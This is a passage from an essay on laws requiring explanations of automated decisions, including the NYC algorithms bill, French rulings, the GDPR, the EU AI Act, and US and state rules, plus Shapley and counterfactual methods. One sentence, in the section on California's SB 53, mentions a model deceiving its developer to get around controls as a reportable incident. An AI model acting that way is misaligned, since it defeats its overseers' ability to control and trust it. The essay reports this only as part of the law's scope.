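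The first requirement fits the belief that a programmer wrote the rules. The code of a neural network wouldn't show how the facts about a person affected the result. The second would work for any system, because a resident could submit the same case twice with different postcodes and compare the results, even if nobody could read the weights.

Vacca's supporters may have understood this. He named danah boyd, Kate Crawford and Cathy O'Neil as influences, and all three have written extensively about systems that learn from data. Harihareswara wanted the same openness for visa lotteries and school assignments, where the code usually contains the procedure, and also for parole and sentencing, where it may not. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, pointed to recent scandals. A DNA testing technique used by the city's medical examiner had put thousands of criminal cases in jeopardy, and the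 news organization ProPublica had found that tools for predicting crime made errors biased against Black people. The DNA technique relied on software written by hand, so it made sense to demand its code. The scandals explain the timing of the bill better than any general belief about AI.

According to Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*, public defenders, privacy researchers and advocates of civil liberties and open data spoke for the bill at a hearing on 16 October, while the city's own technology department opposed it. The NYCLU, the ACLU's New York branch, called the bill a necessary step towards ensuring that algorithms benefit New Yorkers. Hidalgo (2017), in *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, argued that trade secrets should never prevent city government from being accountable. He also asked for a "dictionary" for each algorithm, which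 suggests that he didn't expect the code alone to be enough.

What passed in December was, in the words of Harihareswara, in *Bill 1696 and Learning Old Systems* (2017), "a very amended version". The vote was unanimous, as ArtsJournal's *New York City’s Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017) reports. The final text, the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), no longer required agencies to publish any code. Instead, the mayor had to appoint a task force, which would have 18 months to recommend, among other things:

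- how people could request an explanation of a decision and its basis
- how the city could check whether a system affected some groups disproportionately
- what information would let the public assess how each system works and how the city uses it
- whether agencies could archive their systems and the data behind the systems' predictions

The city was free to ignore the recommendations. The final text describes the technology better than the original summary does, but requires far less. It explicitly covers machine learning, and the point about archiving reflects the fact that a system's behaviour depends on its data. Resistance from the city administration is a more likely cause of the weaker requirements than concern about the limits of source code. Whoever rewrote the bill may have realized that source code explains little about a trained model, but that would have been a reason to ask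 for test results or training data as well, not to drop the duty. The law also protects proprietary information in two places, which would have suited the companies that sell software to the city, though that doesn't prove they lobbied for it.

The task force then failed to get even basic information about the systems the city was using, according to members and observers cited in RealClearPolicy's *NYC's 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms* (2019). Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner who attended some of its meetings, blamed the city for delays, obfuscation and finally outright denials. A spokesman said in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and events and had misrepresented what happened.

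Cahn also complained that officials pictured AI too narrowly. In Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, he writes that they wanted to confine the task force to source code and advanced machine learning, although some of the most powerful automation still runs on Excel or simple scripts. If he is right, this is the clearest case in New York of a narrow picture of AI affecting what people could learn. But the officials may not have believed in that picture, since it was also a convenient way to keep most of their systems out of view.

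Spreadsheets came up again in a later bill that required agencies to report their automated systems. BetaNYC (2021), the civic technology group that Hidalgo led, quotes text that exempts calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, as well as tools for internal management. The exemption ends with the condition that the tool "does not materially affect" people's rights or benefits. If this condition covers the whole list, an agency would still have to report a spreadsheet that decides who gets housing. If it covers only the management tools, the agency could leave that spreadsheet out of its report, even though a tenant could read every formula in it.

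### Algorithms that revise their own rules

By 2018, France had a version of what Vacca had proposed. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale that year lists a right of access to the source code of government algorithms and a duty on agencies to publish the rules that define their main ones. The drafters again used the word "rules". In reply to a parliamentary question, the government said it had based the 2016 law on the principle of transparency. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on legislation, had instead recommended that the law confirm that human involvement in decisions must be real and not just a formality.

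The 2018 bill adapted French law to the GDPR and let agencies make more decisions by algorithm alone. Opposing senators challenged it before the constitutional court. They argued that "self-learning" algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so an agency can't know which rules it has used. They also argued that the agency would be handing its rule-making power to software, and that nobody could publish rules that weren't known in advance.

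The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law's provision on algorithmic decisions, with conditions. It read the provision as allowing only algorithms that follow rules and criteria the agency has defined in advance. The agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If secrecy prevents that description, the agency can't base the decision solely on the algorithm. When someone appeals, officials must reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. The agency must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to the person. The court therefore concluded that an agency can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

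The senators' description exactly fits some systems, which continue training on new data while in use. Applied to other networks, it confuses training with operation, because a network's weights usually stay fixed while it assesses applications. The idea that algorithms keep improving by themselves as people use them did circulate among French lawyers, and the law review article *Le coup de data permanent* states it without qualification. The court's conclusion is narrower than the senators' argument. If an agency trains a network, tests it, fixes the weights and approves that version, the network isn't revising anything, and the exclusion doesn't apply.

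The argument is weakest where it moves from explanation to self-revision, because a system can change without being opaque. Suppose a housing agency recalculates a three-line scorecard every night, and on Tuesday the points for short employment rise from 3 to 4. As long as the agency keeps each version, it can tell a person refused on Tuesday exactly why. Another agency may use a neural network that hasn't changed for a year, yet nobody can explain its decisions in the same way. The network's main legal problem is the requirement for a detailed and intelligible explanation. It might also fail the requirement that the agency define the rules in advance, because although its weights are fixed in advance, it is debatable whether the agency has "defined" them, and the court didn't say.

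The ban on unapproved changes makes sense for a different reason. If the scorecard's points change overnight without approval, two people in identical circumstances may get different answers on Monday and Tuesday, although no official decided that they should. An agency needs legal authority to change its criteria, and it can't pass that authority to software, however readable the software is. The same ordinary principle of administrative law would apply to a clerk who rewrote the rules without approval.

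The senators' picture of self-learning software influenced the decision, since the court repeated it and answered it. But their case rested mainly on legal principles about who may make rules, which did not depend on that picture. The Senate's rapporteur, the member who examined the bill, had proposed a stricter limit in an amendment summarized by the Sénat. It would have allowed fully automated decisions only where the software strictly applied legal rules to facts that someone had established in another way, with an exception for inspections and investigations. That would have ruled out most trained models, whether or not they change. The final law contained no such limit, and the court's phrase "defined in advance" restored at most part of it.

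The same court dealt with university admissions two years later, in a case brought by a national students' union. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) concerns a provision that restricted access to the algorithms universities used to examine applications. The court let the provision stand on the condition that, once admissions were over, each university published the criteria it had used. A list of criteria is probably more useful to a rejected student than the code.

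### Coarse notions in policy documents

Nannini and colleagues examined how well policymakers understand explainability in general. They collected official communications, reports, regulations and technical standards from the EU, US and UK published since 2018, identified common themes, and compared these with research on explanation methods to find gaps. Their main finding is that the policies often rely on "coarse notions" of what an explanation is. The documents tend not to address whether a given explanation is feasible or whether the person receiving it could use it.

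There are exceptions. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines in 2019 that distinguished understanding a system's decisions from understanding its purpose and design. The guidelines also recognized that a layperson and a regulator need different explanations. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI barely mentions explainability.

Nannini and colleagues suggest two causes for the vagueness. Policymakers treat explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk, and researchers don't agree on what counts as a valid explanation. The second cause matters because a law can hardly be more precise than the science it relies on. A vague rule may be written by someone who believes that every system contains a readable reason, or by someone who knows that experts disagree and doesn't want to choose between them. The study compared texts without interviewing the people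 who wrote them, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. It also covers only texts from 2018 onward, which is too late to include the origins of "logic involved".

Vague duties also let companies decide what to provide. Nannini and colleagues worry that this encourages "ethics-washing", in which a company appears responsible without changing much. Companies would therefore have had a motive to lobby for vague wording, but the study contains no evidence that they did.

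### Is the politics inside the code?

In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) argue that calls to open the black box start from a mistaken idea of where politics takes place, so better definitions wouldn't answer their objection. The mistaken idea is that what matters politically is hidden inside the algorithm, which acts on people from outside, and that people are powerless until someone gives them access. Longo and Kudina call this a category mistake, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. His example is a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as if it were another building. Someone who has read the code and then asks to see its politics would be making the same mistake.

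They argue that people can know how a system works without knowing what is at stake, and vice versa. Published code may mean nothing to the public, while Uber drivers have worked out how to exploit surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. Following Hannah Arendt, they hold that political meaning arises when people judge what appears in public and discuss it with others. Their main example is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them, then correct the description or share it online for others to comment on.

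The argument is a good answer to the idea that publishing code is enough. It is a weaker reason to stop asking for access, because a system's internals can be evidence in a political dispute. Whether a lender's network infers applicants' gender from their spending is a technical question, but the answer matters a great deal to anyone who suspects discrimination. Tactics learned from outside can also rest on coincidence, like the theories of the participants who predicted a social media feed correctly for the wrong reason. Someone whose benefits an agency has stopped also can't simply tell the system to try again, as a person can when she dislikes ChatGPT's description of her.

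Many of the rules in this history don't assume that a system's politics are in its code. The American duty to give reasons is meant to prevent discrimination and give people feedback, and the French court required a human to reconsider each appeal. Vacca's original bill comes closest to what Longo and Kudina criticize, though even that bill would have let people test a system from outside. The New York task force's experience supports their criticism better than the bill does. Its members couldn't find out which systems the city was using, and they couldn't have learned from source code which agency had chosen to use a system, or on whom.

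## What the rules in force require to be explained

The GDPR took the phrase "logic involved" from earlier law without specifying whether it meant the steps of a program or the general basis of a decision. The EU Court of Justice has since answered this question in a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. Other laws also require explanations, but some of these are for regulators, the public or companies that buy AI systems rather than the person a decision affects.

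### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is in Article 15.

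The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, not in any of these provisions. This is partly why experts disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation.

It was also unclear which company was responsible when one calculated a score and another acted on it. The Court addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

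*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile operator refused her a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". According to the information it sent her, her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

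The agency sent nothing more after losing, yet the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, considered the duty fulfilled. CK sued again. The administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over, and the expert listed:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value assigned to her for each factor
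- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

These demands fit a scorecard well. A lender could meet them in a few minutes for the three-line card. A neural network has a formula too, but no fixed value for each factor, because the effect of an applicant's age can depend on everything else in her application. The judgment doesn't describe the agency's model, so the expert may have pictured the model correctly.

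### Why the formula was not enough

The Vienna court asked whether the GDPR entitled CK to material of this kind. The CJEU replied that she had "a genuine right to an explanation", but that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy it, because the GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible. The agency must instead explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

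The judges arrived at this wording partly by comparing translations. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. They treated these meanings as complementary, so they didn't have to choose between the steps of a program and the general basis of a decision. Their main argument, however, was about purpose, since people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Many people in the surveys and citizens' juries also wanted explanations so that they could contest decisions.

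The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough for a credit profile. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the lender's statement that two more years in a job would have changed the outcome. It probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because the person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, says that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. The press release isn't binding, and the corresponding sentence in the judgment mentions only which data were used.

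If a lender cites employment stability when its model doesn't use it, the explanation may be clear and plausible, but it doesn't describe what was "actually" applied. The CJEU also held that complex operations don't relieve a company of its duty to explain. A lender therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody can follow its neural network. If it can't find an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible, it seems to need a simpler model or a person to make the decision.

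The Court didn't ask for an account of the network's internal computation, and a full account would probably not be intelligible enough to meet its standard. "Principles" is an awkward word for a trained model, because nobody chose principles for the network. The suggestion about changed data avoids this difficulty, since the lender only has to report what effect a change would have.

### Trade secrets and who can check

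Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't impose such a blanket rule. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores that the expert wanted to show CK.

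CK can therefore only partly check the explanation herself. She is entitled to her own data and to the profile behind the refusal, and if that profile differed from the favourable result the agency sent her, the agency must explain the difference. But an official may be the only outsider who can compare the explanation with the formula. That protects other customers' privacy, but it makes CK's right depend on an authority with enough time and skill. More than five years passed between her victory in the Austrian court and the ruling in Luxembourg, which sent the case back to Vienna.

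### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right may not apply if a loan officer makes the decision herself and treats the network's score as only one consideration. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, fills part of this gap. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain from the deployer (the organization that uses the system) "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

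The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally still fall under the GDPR.

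The deployer has to explain the decision rather than the model. A lender might tell an applicant that an officer refused her because of her existing debts and a poor score, and that the score counted for more. The article does not expressly entitle her to know why the score was poor. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organization that campaigned for the right, insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. If so, the lender would also have to say something about the score, because the applicant can hardly dispute it without knowing what lowered it. The Court's reasoning about CK supports BEUC's reading, although it concerned a different law.

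It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. According to *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it came into force on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its general start date, as the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, confirms in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). However, the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027 (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

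An applicant could argue that she doesn't need the classification rules, since Article 86 refers directly to the annex. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The lender's argument seems stronger, because the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't include the right to an explanation among the rules that authorities began to enforce in August 2026. The rules it lists are those on general-purpose models, prohibited uses, transparency and AI literacy.

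Even after December 2027, many people may be unable to use the right to an explanation under Article 86. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the systems' designs change significantly after the new rules start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this means a private lender could keep using a system from 2027 and never owe anyone an explanation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper by digital rights groups, warns that this gives companies a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline.

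Much will depend on what counts as a change of design. Suppose a lender retrains its network every year on new data. The code and the number of layers stay the same, but the weights change, and so do the decisions. An official who thinks of the code as the design might treat the network as the original system for decades. People could then lose an explanation that the law was meant to give them, because the official misunderstood how AI works.

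The same position paper objects to a change in the public register of AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, can decide that a system used in a high-risk field is not itself high-risk. They must still register it, but the public entry no longer has to include their reasons. This shouldn't affect credit scoring, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals. It could affect software that only sorts or prepares applications. An applicant who suspected that the provider had wrongly exempted such software would have little information to check.

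### Credit refusals in the United States

Under the official commentary on the American credit rules, a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. A plausible but invented reason does not meet this requirement.

The duty is otherwise modest. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It also doesn't have to tell her what change would have led to acceptance. The commentary gives methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and to name the factors on which she fell furthest below it. A lender that uses a neural network first has to estimate how much each factor contributed.

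The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, applied it to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders can't use the complexity or opacity of their models as an excuse for not complying. In 2023, it warned them not to pick reasons from a sample form if those reasons don't match what the model used. For example, a lender that marks someone down for particular purchases may have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

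In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders shouldn't rely on either circular without checking that it still stands. Without the guidance, a lender might feel safer giving vague reasons, but it would still have to give reasons. The duty that the circulars interpreted comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, and neither has an exception for models that are hard to explain.

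### What a supplier must tell the lender

A lender that buys its software can't explain much unless the provider helps. Article 13 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 13*) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as the lender, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight.

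A person can interpret an output without knowing what caused it. If a loan officer reads in the instructions that a score of 0.2 means a one-in-five risk of default, and that the system is less reliable for people under 25, she can use the score sensibly, but she still couldn't tell a 40-year-old applicant why his score was 0.2.

Among other things, the article requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A provider could take "where applicable" to mean that the instructions can omit this description if the system has no such ability. The system would still have to meet the general transparency requirement, which has no such qualification. How much providers must do in practice to meet that requirement will depend largely on technical standards that European standards bodies are still writing.

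Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, suggest that providers attach a card to each explanation, saying which conclusions it supports and which it doesn't. They argue that the cards could help a provider comply with Article 13 and give the deployer material for the explanation it owes under Article 86. This would address a weakness in the rules. A deployer such as a lender has to answer the applicant, but the provider has the technical knowledge, and the words "where applicable" may allow it to withhold much of that knowledge.

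These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay mainly by the late arrival of technical standards and national oversight bodies. EDRi replies that guidance and money for the authorities would have addressed those problems without postponing people's protection. A European lender that buys a credit model in December 2026 must rely on its contract with the supplier for any help with explanations, although the GDPR already requires an explanation of fully automated decisions.

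### California, Colorado and South Korea

California's privacy agency has adopted rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Businesses that use it must comply by 1 January 2027. People will then be able to ask for the purpose of the technology, information about its logic, and how the business used the output to decide. The information about logic must let them understand how the technology processed their data to produce the output, and may include the parameters involved. This is close to what the EU Court required in CK's case.

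The rules protect trade secrets, but a business can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. The rules cover less than they appear to. A business can avoid them by giving real authority over the decision to a person who understands the output, and much of the data that lenders hold falls under a federal law and is therefore exempt from California's privacy act.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and to what degree the AI contributed. Legislators postponed the law to the end of June 2026. They then appear to have replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. If so, Colorado has moved from a rule similar to the American credit notice towards one similar to Article 86.

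South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Under its general principles, people affected by AI should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. More specifically, companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions, must have a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria and, in outline, the training data, as far as is technically feasible. The government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year.

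The Korean wording is the most realistic about trained models, since it doesn't entitle people to an explanation that nobody can produce. But it could reward companies for using opaque models. A lender with a three-line scorecard can explain everything and therefore must, while a competitor with a neural network can claim that much less explanation is feasible. Under the EU Court's ruling, the competitor would still have to find a way to explain its decisions. A Korean regulator could reduce the problem by asking whether a lender could feasibly have used a more explainable model, though the wording doesn't clearly require that.

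### Developers of the most capable models

Laws on the most capable AI models, mostly large language models, are meant to reveal whether a developer has looked for serious dangers and taken precautions, not why a chatbot gave someone a particular answer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The developer must report the deception,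 but the law doesn't require it to trace the computation that led to it.

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires safety documents and incident reports rather than an account of how a model works internally. Amendments brought it closer to SB 53, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. The EU's code of practice, which FPF dates to 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it describe their models' architecture, training process and data in a standard form. Those with the most capable models also commit to testing for serious risks, reporting the results to the Commission's AI Office and notifying it of serious incidents. The code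 mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure, but doesn't require it.

One phrase in the AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation of a model's internals. An annex on general-purpose models requires developers to document what the model is designed to optimize for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Parameters are essentially the weights. A developer could explain their relevance in a sentence for the three-line scorecard, but nobody could do so for each weight in a large language model. The words "as applicable" presumably mean that developers don't have to try. The phrase about parameters seems to date from when drafters had smaller models in mind, and a similar one appears in the Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems.

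The Omnibus also gives the AI Office a power that could reach further: under the European Parliament and Council's text, it may order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". According to FPF, the Office's remit includes AI in very large online platforms and systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. During an inspection, officials can question staff, so they could ask why a chatbot behaves as it does, and the Office can impose daily penalties to compel correct and complete answers. A company can hand over its code, weights and test results, but it can't describe steps in the model's computation that nobody has identified. Officials will have to decide when "we don't know" is an acceptable answer.

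The table shows what these laws require as of December 2026. None of them imposes a standing duty to give a complete account of a model's internal computation.

| Rule and status | Who receives the explanation | What must be explained | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (in force) | A person subject to a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Complexity is no excuse; an authority or court weighs trade secrets |
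| AI Act, Article 86 (formally since August 2026; practical effect uncertain before December 2027) | A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No feasibility limit; other laws may restrict the right |
| US credit notices (in force) | A refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | No feasibility limit |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The deployer | How to interpret and use the output | Information on explaining outputs only "where applicable" |
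| California's rules on automated decisions (compliance by January 2027) | A person who asks about a significant decision | The logic, the output and its use in the decision | Trade secrets, but no feasibility limit |
| Colorado's replacement law (apparently from January 2027) | A person who receives an adverse decision | The decision and the software's part in it | No clear feasibility limit |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force; fines suspended) | A person affected by high-impact AI | The result, the main criteria and an outline of the training data | Only what is technically feasible |
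| California's SB 53 (in force) | The public and a state office | Safety framework, risk assessments and incidents | Companies may redact secrets and security details |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public and the state | Safety framework and incidents | Companies may redact sensitive details |
| EU rules and code for general-purpose models (in force; the code is voluntary) | The AI Office and companies that build on the model | Design, training, tests, risks and incidents | The relevance of parameters only "as applicable" |

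## What explanation methods can show about a single decision

Of the explanations that laws require for refused applicants, two are concrete enough to compute: the main reasons for the decision and a change that would have reversed it. Feature attribution is meant to identify the reasons, and counterfactual explanation is meant to find the change. Both methods work on any model that turns facts about a person into a score, including one simple enough to check by hand.

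Suppose a lender calculates a score as 0.5 × income − debt, with both amounts in thousands, and accepts anyone who reaches 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 5, which is 15 points short. To divide those 15 points between income and debt, the lender has to compare her with someone. If it picks an accepted customer with an income of 50 and a debt of 5, who scores exactly 20, her lower income accounts for 10 of the points and her higher debt for 5. But the lender could equally well pick a customer with an income of 44 and a debt of 2, who also scores exactly 20. Income would then account for 7 points and debt for 8.

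| Reference person | Points due to income | Points due to debt | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 5 | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| Income 44, debt 2 | −7 | −8 | −15 |

The applicant failed mainly because of her income when compared with the first customer, and mainly because of her debt when compared with the second. Both explanations are correct, and the ambiguity remains even though the formula is fully visible. "Why did you refuse me?" is short for "Why did you refuse me and accept someone else?", so the answer depends on who the other person is.

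The main reason isn't necessarily the best thing to act on, either. If the lender's letter gives debt as the main reason, the applicant may pay off all of it, but she would then score 15 and fail again.

### Shapley values

In this formula, a thousand of debt costs one point whatever the applicant earns. Most trained models are less tidy. Suppose the lender also deducts 4 points from anyone whose income is below 35 and whose debt is above 8. The applicant now scores 1, and the extra 4 points belong to neither fact alone. Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, settle such cases by averaging:

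φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φ<sub>i</sub> is feature i's share, and n is the number of features. The sum covers every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. The last bracket is the effect of switching feature i to the applicant's value after switching those in S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

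Two features can be switched in only two orders. For the customer with an income of 50 and a debt of 5, switching income first lowers the score from 20 to 10, and switching debt then lowers it to 1 because the deduction now applies. In the other order, switching debt lowers the score from 20 to 15, and switching income then lowers it to 1. Income's share is the average of −10 and −14, which is −12. Debt's share is the average of −9 and −5, which is −7. The shares add up to the full 19-point gap, and each includes half of the deduction.

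For a network with 40 inputs, the sum has about 550 billion terms for each input, so software usually estimates it. The most widely used software, SHAP, also tends to replace the single reference person with an average over many people.

### Choosing the comparison

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposed using Shapley values for American credit notices, with a reference point that the model accepts. A simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter. The model combined many decision trees. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payments accounted for the largest part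 of the gap. Those with payment histories more like the applicant's used only 27% of their credit on average, so when they were the reference, use of credit became the main reason.

The official commentary on the American rules describes a comparison with all applicants as well as one with people who only just passed, so lenders have some freedom to choose. Further research won't identify the right comparison, because each one answers a different question. A regulator could prescribe one, or require lenders to choose one in advance and state it in the letter. With two features, the choice affects little more than the order of the reasons, but if a model has 40 features and the letter lists four, it can determine which ones the applicant hears about.

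Shapley values computed this way describe the model's score, not the applicant's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov separately measure how much a fact changes the estimated risk once the lender knows the rest of the record. If people with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and learning this applicant's use of credit raises the estimate to 20%, that fact multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. If two entries record the same missed payment, neither changes the estimate, because a lender who has one learns nothing from the other. The model may still deduct points for both, and Shapley values would correctly show both deductions, so the applicant could easily conclude that she has two problems when she has one.

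### Changes that would have reversed the decision

A counterfactual explanation doesn't require a reference person. Under the original formula, the applicant would have passed with an income of 60 and the same debt (30 − 10 = 20), or with an income of 40 and no debt (20 − 0 = 20).

But there are infinitely many such changes, so the lender again has to choose. The usual advice is to report the smallest change, but "smallest" can mean several things. The first option changes only one fact, while the second changes two by just 10 each, and no possible change is smaller than that if a thousand of income counts the same as a thousand of debt. Neither criterion considers what the applicant can manage. Doubling her income is probably out of reach, and whether she could clear her debt and earn a third more depends on things the lender doesn't know.

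This freedom lets a lender hide discrimination. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a model that rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have accepted her if she were a man earning €28,000. It would also have accepted her as a woman if she had a permanent job, earned €26,000 and were a year older. A lender that has promised to report the change that affects the fewest facts must give her the first answer. But if the lender sees the possible answers before announcing that it prefers the smallest change in size, a standard formula puts the second answer narrowly ahead.

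Hinns and colleagues tested whether an outside auditor could detect such cherry-picking. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure often couldn't, because honest explanations vary so much that the selected ones don't stand out. The researchers recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cheating afterwards. Instead of relying on the lender's explanations, an auditor who can query the model could change the applicant's gender and run the model again. That would reveal whether the model uses gender directly, but not whether it infers gender from her spending.

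Counterfactuals are also more useful for planning than for contesting a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates reversing a decision by changing one's circumstances from contesting it, and argues that counterfactuals and other common methods are of limited value for contesting. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that a person can contest a decision if she has enough information to demand that the lender revoke it. "An income of 60 would have been enough" rarely gives her that. If the letter also states the income the lender recorded, she may spot a wrong figure. But she won't learn why a thousand of debt subtracts twice as many points as a thousand of income adds, let alone whether that is justified. This is a serious gap because the EU Court based CK's right to an explanation largely on her right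 to contest the decision.

### When methods disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between the methods' feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order. Even so, people widely treat these methods as interchangeable.

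*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most such disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities, which isn't a defect. It says researchers should check that two methods explain the same output, use the same reference data and have small estimation errors before calling them inconsistent. The loan example supports this view, since both sets of figures came from one method and neither contains an error. That explanation may satisfy a researcher, but an applicant receives a single letter and has no way of knowing that another correct letter would have named a different main reason.

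The reasons given for a decision can also depend on the type of model used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models of different types that made the same predictions, and found that their attributions could still differ. Two lenders with equally accurate models might therefore refuse the same person for different reasons, and both could report their reasons truthfully.

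One might hope to find the best explanation by testing which is most faithful, but the tests disagree too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three established tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

- sufficiency keeps only the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the model still supports the same result
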